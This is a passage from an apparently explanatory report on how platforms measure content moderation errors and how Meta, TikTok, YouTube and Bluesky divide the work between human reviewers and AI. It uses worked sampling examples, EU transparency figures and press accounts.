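The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the sample needs about 750 posts, which take seven and a half hours to read at 100 an hour. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The sample size is almost the same whether the service removed 100,000 posts or 10 million, but a separate estimate for each of 24 languages would take 18,000 posts and 180 hours.

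The formula is slightly optimistic when errors are rare, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. If auditors find 15 mistakes in 750 removals, the formula puts the true rate between 1% and 3%, while a more careful method puts it between about 1.2% and 3.3%.

When auditors find no errors in a sample, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A clean sample of 3,000 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. That limit would be reassuring for removals, but it is too loose to be much use for the 987,330 posts a day that the example classifier lets through. The classifier could be missing as many as 987 violations a day and catching only 73% of the total. It actually misses 300, and auditors who checked 3,000 of the posts it lets through would find no violations about 40% of the time.

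With 300 violations among 987,330 passed posts, reviewers auditing a random sample would read about 3,300 posts, which takes 33 hours, for each violation they find. To estimate the number of missed violations to within about 50%, they would need to find about 15, which means reading 50,000 posts over 500 hours.

### Looking where misses are likely

Auditors find more violations if they read more of the posts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 240 of the 300 missed violations are among the 50,000 passed posts with the highest scores, and the other 60 are among the remaining 937,330. The service audits 2,000 posts from each group.

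| Group | Posts | Violations auditors find, on average | Posts each one stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50,000 | 9.6 | 25 | 240 |
| The rest | 937,330 | 0.13 | 469 | 60 |

A random audit of 4,000 posts would find about 1.2 violations, an eighth as many. The correction in the fourth column is essential because the service oversampled risky posts. If it applied the raw rate to all posts, it would estimate 2,400 missed violations instead of 300.

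Auditors find eight times as many violations, but the typical error in the estimate shrinks by only about a third, because a single violation in the low-scoring group adds 469 to the estimate. That group is still worth sampling because it is the only place where auditors could find a type of violation that the software doesn't recognise at all.

Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

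views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection. To correct the estimate, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection. The views cancel out, so a post with a score of 0.5 counts about a fifth as much as one with a score of 0.1. In three policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label after adding the risk score to the formula as it did when sampling by views alone.

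The gain in precision was again smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Relying much more heavily on the score widened the margin again, by a factor of nearly three. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimate stayed correct on average, but the margin grew by between 27% and 63%. All five researchers work at Pinterest, which keeps its actual violation rates confidential.

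*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes an older method that estimates the violation rate, and an upper limit for it, by combining a small labelled sample with the classifier's scores for every post. The method depends on a statistical model of the classifier's errors.

Sampling posts by views helps a service learn what its users saw. But this method almost never selects threats sent to one person, so a service also needs a sample in which every post has an equal chance of selection.

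### When auditors are wrong

Auditors also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort an audit's result. Suppose auditors catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.1% of permitted posts. If they read everything the example classifier let through, they would find 270 of the 300 real violations and wrongly flag 987 permitted posts. The service would then estimate that it had missed 1,257 violations instead of 300.

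Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (auditors' recall − false-alarm rate)

This brings the figure back to 300, but only if the service knows its auditors' false-alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the corrected figure would be 80. Having an expert confirm every violation that auditors report is safer, and means checking only about a dozen of the 4,000 posts in the weighted sample.

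Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which costs about 95% less than human labeling. Before relying on the model for a policy, the company compares its labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and experts recheck the posts behind any suspicious rise. These human checks matter most when the auditing model resembles the one that made the original decisions, since the two may share mistakes.

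### What appeals can show

Services already have appeal records, but the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the error rate because it depends on who appeals and how the second reviewer works. Suppose the example service automatically removes everything above its higher threshold. Of the 3,097 posts it removes a day, 997 are permitted, an error rate of 32%.

| Who appeals, and who reviews | Appeals | Successful | Success rate |
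|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of wronged users and 1% of rule-breakers; accurate reviewers | 71 | 50 | 70% |
| 5% of wronged users and 20% of rule-breakers; accurate reviewers | 470 | 50 | 11% |
| As in the first row, but reviewers see the first decision and uphold four in five wrongful removals | 71 | 10 | 14% |

The true error rate is 32% in every row. A widely quoted European figure has the same problem. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. That does not mean 30% of all decisions were wrong. The eight largest social media platforms alone recorded 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025, which suggests that users contest only a small share.

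Changes in appeals can still be a useful warning. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that wrongful removals increased at least somewhat, but measuring the increase would require checking the removals themselves.

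Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose instead using the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. This works no matter who chooses to appeal, as long as each successful appeal corrects a real mistake. In the first row of the table, 50 successful appeals out of 3,097 removals mean an error rate of at least 1.6%. This is far below the true rate of 32%, but it is enough to show that a service had broken a promise to keep wrongful removals under 1%.

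In the paper's example, a platform with a limit of 3% reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. The platform has exceeded its limit unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes. It doesn't need to wait for every appeal to arrive, because later appeals can only raise the number of reversals. The paper is theoretical and reports no test on real records.

The method works only if the reversals the service counts come from the same set of removals it divides by. The service should leave out posts restored because the user supplied new evidence or the policy changed. It can also have people recheck a sample of successful appeals without telling them the outcome. A low count doesn't show that the removals were correct, since a service can reduce it by rejecting more appeals, so rejected appeals need checking too. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the first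 half of 2025, when independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute to these bodies are an unusual group, so this is not a general error rate either.

User reports provide similar evidence about missed violations. If users report 100 of the posts that the example classifier missed and reviewers confirm that they are violations, the classifier's recall is at most 2,700 out of 2,800, or 96%. Its true recall is 90%. The calculation must include violations that other systems removed, or this upper limit will be too low.

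A service can also compare its appeals with its audit. If the audit estimates at most 60 wrongful removals but the service has granted 80 appeals, at least one of the two records is wrong. But agreement between them does not show that moderation is good. If the software gets worse, an accurate audit will give a higher estimate of wrongful removals, so the two records will still agree.

### What the European transparency reports measure

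Large platforms in the EU now have to publish error rates in a common format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, and a description of how the platform calculated them. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025.

The table shows overall figures collected by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The last column is a calculation. If the three figures for a platform describe the same set of items, they determine roughly what share of those items broke a rule:

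share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
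| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

A program that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% for user content, because only about 1% of the items broke a rule. The software's recall was 0.15%, so it caught about one violation in 670. Trujillo and colleagues question whether YouTube calculated this figure in the same way as the 99.96% for ads.

TikTok's precision is also hard to interpret. If 96% of the items broke a rule, software that removed everything would have had 96% precision, close to the reported 97.6%. A rate that high would fit a test consisting mostly of posts the software had already flagged, and recall on such a test leaves out violations the software did not detect. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same items. Its parent company, Snap, published its report in February 2026 and replaced it in April with *European Union DSA Transparency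 Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Meta's figures for Facebook, 96% precision and 52% recall, are equally hard to compare with the others without knowing what Meta tested.

The reports should also break the error rates down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Country figures can hide high error rates in a minority language. A platform could make few errors in Spain overall but many on posts in Basque, which has no row in the template because it isn't an official EU language.

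According to Agarwal and colleagues, the rules do not settle what "accuracy" means. A platform could calculate it by reviewing a sample of decisions again, or as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. With the second method, rejecting more appeals would improve the published figure. The rules also do not require platforms to set an error target in advance, so outsiders have no commitment to check the results against.

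Platforms use the template to report how many appealed decisions they upheld, reversed or partly reversed, and the median time they took. The complaints come both from users whose posts the platform restricted and from people whose reports it rejected, so a reversal can mean either a wrongful removal or a missed violation.

Outsiders also need a reliable count of removals to calculate a minimum error rate from reversals. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions shows only 170,000 such actions. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

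### Trying automation silently

Before a service automates a category, it can run the software alongside its reviewers. The software records a decision on each post, but only the reviewer's decision takes effect, and the reviewer doesn't see the software's. Experts then judge all the posts where the two disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

Suppose the trial covers 10,000 posts. The software and the reviewers differ on 800, and the experts side with the software on 500 of these and with the reviewers on 300. In a sample of 750 of the 9,200 posts on which the two agree, the experts find that both are wrong on 15, or 2%, which suggests about 184 shared errors in all. The software is therefore wrong on about 484 posts (4.8%) and the reviewers on about 684 (6.8%). The experts read 1,550 posts instead of 10,000.

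The service should count wrongful removals and missed violations separately, because software can make fewer mistakes in total but more of the harmful kind. The service should also set its error limits before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the software meets.

A silent trial cannot show how users will respond once the software makes the decisions. Some will reword their posts to get past it. A service can start by automating a random tenth of the category and compare the results with the rest before automating more. It needs a new trial whenever it changes the model or rewrites the policy.

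### When the average hides a language

Suppose a trial covers a week of posts in three languages. Reviewers are wrong on 6% of posts in each language. The software makes fewer mistakes than they do in English and German but many more in Maltese.

| Language | Posts | Reviewers' errors | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 4,800 (6%) | 3,200 (4%) |
| German | 18,000 | 1,080 (6%) | 720 (4%) |
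| Maltese | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 300 (15%) |
| All | 100,000 | 6,000 (6%) | 4,220 (4.2%) |

Automation cuts errors by 30% on average, and a service that set only an overall error limit of 5% would approve it, even though Maltese speakers would face two and a half times as many mistakes as before. An ordinary audit would probably miss this, since a random sample of 750 posts would contain only about 15 in Maltese, with perhaps two errors among them.

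A separate Maltese sample of about 180 decisions by reviewers and 180 by the software would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If it did, the service could automate English and German and leave Maltese to people. That would take 20 hours of review a week and lower the overall error rate to 4.0%, which is better than automating everything would achieve.

Each language therefore needs its own limit, such as requiring software to do no worse than reviewers do now. If a language has too few posts for a useful weekly sample, the service can combine several weeks and have people keep making the decisions until the sample is large enough. The same applies to dialects.

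Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each check has a 2.5% chance of producing one, 20 independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one. A first alarm in a low-risk category is a reason to take a larger sample before deciding whether to abandon automation.

### Returning work to people

The service should decide in advance what result would end automation and who has the authority to end it. If the limit for wrongful removals is 3% and auditors read 750 removals a week, they should expect about 22 mistakes when the true rate is at the limit. Finding 34 or more would be strong evidence that the rate is above it. If mistakes in a category of content could lead to a death, the service should return that category to human reviewers on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for strong evidence, and investigate afterwards,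 because a week of unnecessary review does little harm by comparison.

Small audits detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, a service needs to audit about 1,140 posts from before the change and as many from after it. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in its violation rate. It alerts an employee when a weekly change is large enough to detect reliably.

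A service can return work to people only if it still has enough reviewers. Reviewing the example service's 12,670 flagged posts takes 16 shifts a day, so a team cut to two shifts could not handle them all. The service could return only posts in the worst-affected language, or replace automatic removal with warning screens until it has hired more staff. It should also recheck posts that the software removed before the alarm, because most of the people who posted them will not have appealed.

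Reviewers may also lose their skill in a category they no longer see. Raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study seemed to become more accurate with practice, so a long break could plausibly make them less accurate. To keep reviewers in practice, the service can send them a random 5% of the posts in an automated category, without showing them the software's decision. For the example queue, that is 634 posts a day, which take a little over six hours to review. The same reviews also provide the random sample for the audit, with 750 posts reviewed in less than two days.

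## How platforms have set the balance

YouTube expanded automatic removal in 2020, then returned some of the work to human reviewers within months. Meta and TikTok have since cut review teams and let software make more of the decisions. Bluesky, a much smaller network, publishes a log of its moderation labels that outsiders can use to work out roughly how it divides the work between people and software.

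| Platform | Software's share of the work | People's share | Published measure | Who did the measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2020 | More removals with no prior review | Appeals | Removals, appeals and restored videos | YouTube |
| Meta, 2025–26 | A growing part of routine review | Policy, some appeals, reports to police | Precision, and errors compared with reviewers | Meta |
| TikTok, 2024–25 | Over 85% of removals | The other removals | Share of removals that software makes | TikTok |
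| Bluesky, 2025 | Most labels on sexual and graphic images | Labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance | Delay, precision and recall | Outside researchers |

### YouTube without its reviewers

When offices closed in March 2020, YouTube had fewer reviewers at work and let software remove more videos that nobody had checked. For suspected violent extremism and material that might harm children, it chose to accept more wrongful removals to leave fewer violations up, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It mostly withheld strikes, which can lead to a channel's closure, when no person had reviewed the video. The table uses YouTube's transparency reports for the first half of 2020.

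| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Success rate of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the success rate of appeals doubled. More appeals without merit would have lowered that rate, so wrongful removals probably became more common. If every restored video had been removed by mistake, at least 0.7% of removals were wrong in the first quarter and at least 1.4% in the second. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the first quarter includes two weeks of the new arrangement and some appeals concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter.

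In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing reviewers back because software could not match their precision. This was presumably easier because YouTube had sent its reviewers home without dismissing them. A platform that has ended its contracts with review companies would first have to hire and train people.

### Meta starts to publish its mistakes

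Meta made its first big change of this period in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed some of its rules on speech. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that the old system had made too many mistakes, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Many observers saw the changes as an attempt to appease Donald Trump's new administration, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Meta also halved the amount of harmful content that its software removed automatically, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

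At the end of that year the company published its first worldwide figures for the precision of its removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Up to one removal in ten on Facebook, and roughly one in eight on Instagram, was therefore a mistake. The figures combine removals by people and software, so they don't show which made more errors.

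Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That is a share of all posts, not of removals, so it is a much weaker measure of how accurate the removals were. A platform that removed one post in every 1,200 could make the same claim even if every removal was wrong.

Neither figure includes missed violations. Meta estimates those by having people label samples of content and calculating the prevalence of each kind of violation. The estimates depend on the labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.09% to 0.11% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram in late 2025, up from 0.06% to 0.07% a quarter earlier. Meta attributes this apparent increase of about half to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

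Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which will make the effects of its new enforcement harder to see. If measured prevalence falls, either the software is removing more violations or the new labelling method is detecting fewer of them. Having people and AI label the same sample for a few months would distinguish between the two explanations.

Meta disclosed in the same report that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. Meta now reports every six months instead of every quarter, so outsiders will wait longer to learn of such episodes. Meta says it made the change to match the timetable of the EU's Digital Services Act.

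### The plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside review companies. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supply Meta's moderators.

The announcement gives two examples of work that suits software: repetitive review of graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. The second is riskier. Software can react faster than a review team that needs retraining, but when tactics change, earlier test results become a poor guide to the software's current errors.

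People would continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the AI, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta's two documents from that day differ on one of these decisions, appeals against disabled accounts. On its transparency site, Meta says that expert teams make the final decision, but in the announcement it says only that people "play a key role". Under the second description, software could decide most appeals and leave the difficult ones to people, which the first description rules out.

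Meta's condition for change is strict on paper. It will let AI take the lead only when the technology has consistently done better than existing systems "in all of our tests", and it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That resembles the silent trial a cautious service would run. The early results it released are harder to judge:

- The AI found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught.
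- It caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most frequently copied celebrities fell by over 80%.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

The first result doesn't include a count of the legitimate messages or accounts that the same software blocked. The second could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%, and those changes would affect users very differently. The last two are more persuasive because they measure what people on the platform saw or reported, though other changes at the company could have contributed to them.

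Meta also says that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Covering a language means only that the software can process it. The software may still make many more errors in some languages than in others, as the classifiers in the Twitter audit did.

### Half of the review requests

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of the first half to 2025, before Meta announced its plan. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says only that it had already happened.

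The pace matters because Meta had said in March that the change would take years and depend on tests. The effect also depends on which requests were involved, and the share alone gives little information about that. Losing half the requests would hardly affect the quality of decisions if they were repeated reports of obvious spam, but it would be a much larger change if they concerned disputed hate speech.

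Meta told the newspaper that, in tests since March, its language models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts, 13% fewer errors would lower the rate to 8.7%, or about 165 fewer mistakes a day in the example queue of 12,670 posts. If reviewers catch 60 of every 100 violations, 10% more would be 66. These gains would be useful, especially at a much lower price per decision, but most errors would remain.

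Moderation could also have got worse in some languages even though the average improved. If reviewers err equally often in every language, 13% fewer mistakes overall could mean 20% fewer in the languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions and 50% more in the rest. In March Meta had promised to wait for better results in all its tests, a stricter standard than a better average.

The Argentine news site Infobae points out that the figures come from Meta's internal tests. In the material it consulted, it found no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. To judge them, an outsider would also need to know how common violations were in the test and whether the AI was compared with experienced staff or with contractors who had 30 seconds per post.

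It is unclear which model the figures describe. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Yet Meta gave the same two percentages in November and attributed them to its latest tests. Either the new tests matched the old ones to the percentage point or Meta was repeating an earlier result.

Meta trains these models on its reviewers' past decisions. A model that learns from many people can avoid the occasional slips of any one reviewer, which may explain part of its advantage. But it will also learn any misreading that most of them shared. When Meta changes a rule, it will need new examples from people who understand the change.

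### What employees and users report

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who called the change a mess. They said that the AI often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee said they tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that the company had disbanded them. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to get help with a complicated case.

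Accounts of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae puts it at half or a third. Meta replied that any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy were baseless, repeated its test results and said users could appeal.

The employees spoke anonymously, and because they fear for their jobs, they have a reason to think badly of the software replacing them. But they are also among the few people who see the decisions up close, and an insider had told the Financial Times much the same in June. Their accounts are evidence that particular failures happened, but not of how often.

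Both sides could be right. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta uses it to make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. With fewer people available to correct them, each mistake also lasts longer. Employees also pointed out that software acts much faster than a person, so a single fault reaches more users before anyone notices.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first six months of 2026. Infobae, citing the website Tech Times's description of the group's report, says the incidents came from 44 countries and 514 of them (78%) happened on Meta's platforms. Some news reports place all 657 on Meta's platforms, but this is probably a misreading, since Infobae's version accounts for both the 657 and the 514.

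The group had recorded 210 cases on Meta in all of 2025, so 514 in half a year is nearly five times the monthly rate. Wrongful restrictions may have become more common, or more people may have heard of the group and written to it. The count also includes only incidents that one organisation could document. Infobae notes that they do not prove that every decision was wrong or that AI caused it.

In the group's records, users reported an appeal in 296 cases, and only 98 of these had a documented reply. Nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a mistaken ban only through more AI. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision, unless many users never reach that stage.

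In its first review of how Meta disables accounts, published on 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board recommended clearer explanations for users who lose an account and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases. The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta. The company says that it responds publicly to each one, and that it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025. Because that figure includes recommendations Meta has agreed only to explore, it is a weak guide to what the company will do about appeals.

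### Tests from outside Meta

Two campaign groups have tried to measure the opposite error, harmful content that Meta leaves up. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram through its ordinary reporting tool. According to Fox Business, Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or 7.5% of the total. In 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report.

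The 7.5% reflects Meta's rules as well as its enforcement. The ADL chose posts that it considered hateful or extremist, and Meta had relaxed its rules the year before, so some of the posts may not have broken them. The 20 replies about capacity are better evidence about enforcement, because Instagram's rules made no difference if it had no one to review a report. In those cases, even a moderately accurate automated system would have been an improvement.

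The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the 2025 changes. Ynetnews reports that comments expressing targeted hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. Counts can rise because people post more about politics, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in targeted hate.

These numbers are poor evidence about AI moderation, though they are sometimes read that way. The center attributes the rise to Meta's decision to remove less content proactively, which it made before announcing the new AI systems. If the center is right, the lawmakers received more abuse because Meta used less automation.

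### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has cut jobs office by office. Thubron's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI* lists 500 job cuts in Malaysia in 2024 and about 150 in Berlin in 2025. In Berlin, the company closed its whole trust and safety department, and workers went on strike for a day. In London, the Communication Workers Union expected about 300 people to lose their jobs. TikTok announced the London cuts in August 2025, a week before staff there were due to vote on joining a union.

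AI only partly explains the closure of the Berlin team. The company was also moving the work to regional centres such as Lisbon and Dublin. Friedrichs reported a base wage of five euros an hour in Portugal, so having German posts reviewed there shifts part of the human work to cheaper staff, however much the company has also automated.

TikTok told the Financial Times that AI identifies and removes over 85% of the content taken down for breaking its rules. This figure measures how removals are split between software and people, not how accurate they are. Suppose software makes 850 of 1,000 removals and people make the other 150. If the software also deleted 500 harmless videos, its share would rise to 90%. Its share would also rise if the company dismissed half its reviewers and human removals fell by half as a result.

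In the autumn of 2025 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, wrote to TikTok to ask what evidence it had that it could make the London cuts without putting users at greater risk. TikTok defended the reorganisation as a way to make moderation more effective. A useful answer would compare missed violations and wrongful removals in the UK before and after an earlier round of cuts. The 85% figure does not provide that comparison.

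### Inferring human review on Bluesky

Bluesky's moderators and software attach labels to posts, such as "rude" or "self-harm", and each label hides the post, adds a warning or appears beside it. Anyone can download the log of these labels, and Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* to estimate which decisions people make. They measured how long after a post's publication each label was applied, for about 10.7 million labels from 2025. They assumed that software had applied the labels that arrived in large numbers within seconds, and that delays of hours or days indicated substantial human involvement.

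The table compares some of the delays with what Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 says about the same labels.

| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Bluesky's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual images | 5.5 seconds | 2.8–9.8 seconds | Mostly automatic |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6–33.9 seconds | People apply 18% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7–19 seconds | People apply 8% |
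| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4–15.7 days | People apply it |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6–20.5 days | People apply it |
| Sexual art | 10.8 days | 1.3–43.1 days | People apply 0% |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3–9.7 hours | – |

The first half of the inference is sound, because no review team could judge millions of images within ten seconds of their publication. The slower labels are also consistent with Bluesky's own figures. A quarter of nudity labels took longer than 34 seconds and 5% took longer than 32 days, so the 18% that Bluesky says people apply could be among the slower ones. For self-harm, between 5% and 25% of labels were slow, and Bluesky says people apply 8%.

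A long delay is weaker evidence of human review, because a post may sit for a week before a user reports it, and software could then label it in a second. Fully automatic labels also came late for some posts with links to other websites, because the system had to fetch the picture first.

Two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with the assumption that a long delay means a person was involved. Bluesky says that people applied none of the labels for sexual art in 2025, although the median delay was almost 11 days. Singh and colleagues cite the company's previous report, which says it mostly used the label when artists appealed against an automatic one. Appeals would explain the delay, but that report describes 2024, and the explanation contradicts the 0% in the later report. Either Bluesky counted appeals differently in 2025 or software applied these labels long after publication, in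 which case a long delay doesn't always mean that a person was involved.

The takedown row also looks odd, because half of the roughly 214,000 takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post appeared. People post at all hours, so if moderators cleared a queue during working hours, the delays should be spread over most of a day. The narrow range looks more like the result of a timer or a scheduled batch, perhaps one that carries out decisions people have already made. It could also come from a few spam campaigns that posted at similar hours. The researchers class takedowns as having more human oversight, but the delays alone are not enough to confirm that.

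The check is also somewhat circular, because the researchers wanted to verify what platforms claim about human oversight, but the best available test of their method was Bluesky's own claims. The delays are still useful for exposing a crude falsehood, such as a claim that people review every nudity label when half of those labels arrive within eight seconds.

### How accurate Bluesky's labels are

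Singh and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% of them were harmful. Agreement was 90% for the labels that software mostly applies and 76% for the others. It was lowest for "rude", at 51%. Almost all the posts labelled rude were replies, and the researchers read each one without the surrounding conversation, which the moderators could probably see. The lower agreement therefore does not show that the moderators were worse than the software.

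The sample included about 111 posts for each label, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. The label for explicit sexual images makes up about 70% of Bluesky's labels on posts, and the researchers agreed with every use of it that they checked. If each label counted in proportion to its use, agreement would be about 95%.

Recall was much lower. In 1,000 random posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%. Majumdar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, put it at 12%. Bluesky had caught six of the ten posts that called for a label applied mostly by software, but none of the 17 that called for labels that relied more on people. Moderators usually see only what users report or software flags, so most rude or intolerant posts never reach them.

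The researchers then looked at why software misses images. Bluesky buys scores from Hive, whose classifiers rate each picture for about a hundred visual features, and Bluesky's own rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. The researchers collected 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through a public version of the rules from 2024. In a check, that version reproduced 93% of Bluesky's labels.

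The rules flagged 47 of the 336. Annotators judged 36 of the remaining 289 harmful. In 22 of these, a relevant score came fairly close to the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were for features that no rule used, such as suggestive poses.

If images within a set range of scores went to human review, reviewers would see the 22 near misses. The cost would depend on how many harmless images fall in the same range, which can't be estimated from this sample because the researchers picked images that resembled harmful ones. The other 14 need new rules, or a random audit that would reveal the gap.

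### When a chatbot conversation reaches a person

Chatbot developers also screen conversations and pass some to human reviewers, but these conversations are private, and the reviewers decide whether to close an account or call the police. OpenAI described its procedure for ChatGPT in August 2025. When its systems detect a user who appears to be planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team that is trained on the company's usage policies and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

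A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 drew scrutiny to that threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered alerting Canadian police but concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. After the attack, it said it would loosen its criteria for contacting police.

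In this case, software had flagged the account and people had examined it. The dispute is about the rule they applied, and more reviewers following the same rule would probably have reached the same decision.

A looser rule would lead to more reports about people who are not dangerous. If one in every 1,000 people whose accounts are closed for violent content would go on to attack someone, referring them all would report 999 others to the police for every attacker. Some of those would be novelists or people describing frightening thoughts they did not intend to act on. Reviewers can reduce that number by reading the whole conversation, but they cannot question the user or check whether the user owns a gun. The police can do both, which is an argument for referring some cases that fall short of an imminent threat.

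Outsiders cannot measure the errors the way they did on Bluesky, because there is no public log to sample. An independent auditor with confidential access could check a random selection of flagged conversations, including those that reviewers decided not to refer.

### Cost, law and public pressure

Saving money is the most obvious motive for the recent cuts, and the most disputed. Heise, citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that Meta is automating moderation mainly to help pay for its enormous investments in AI. The savings would run to billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

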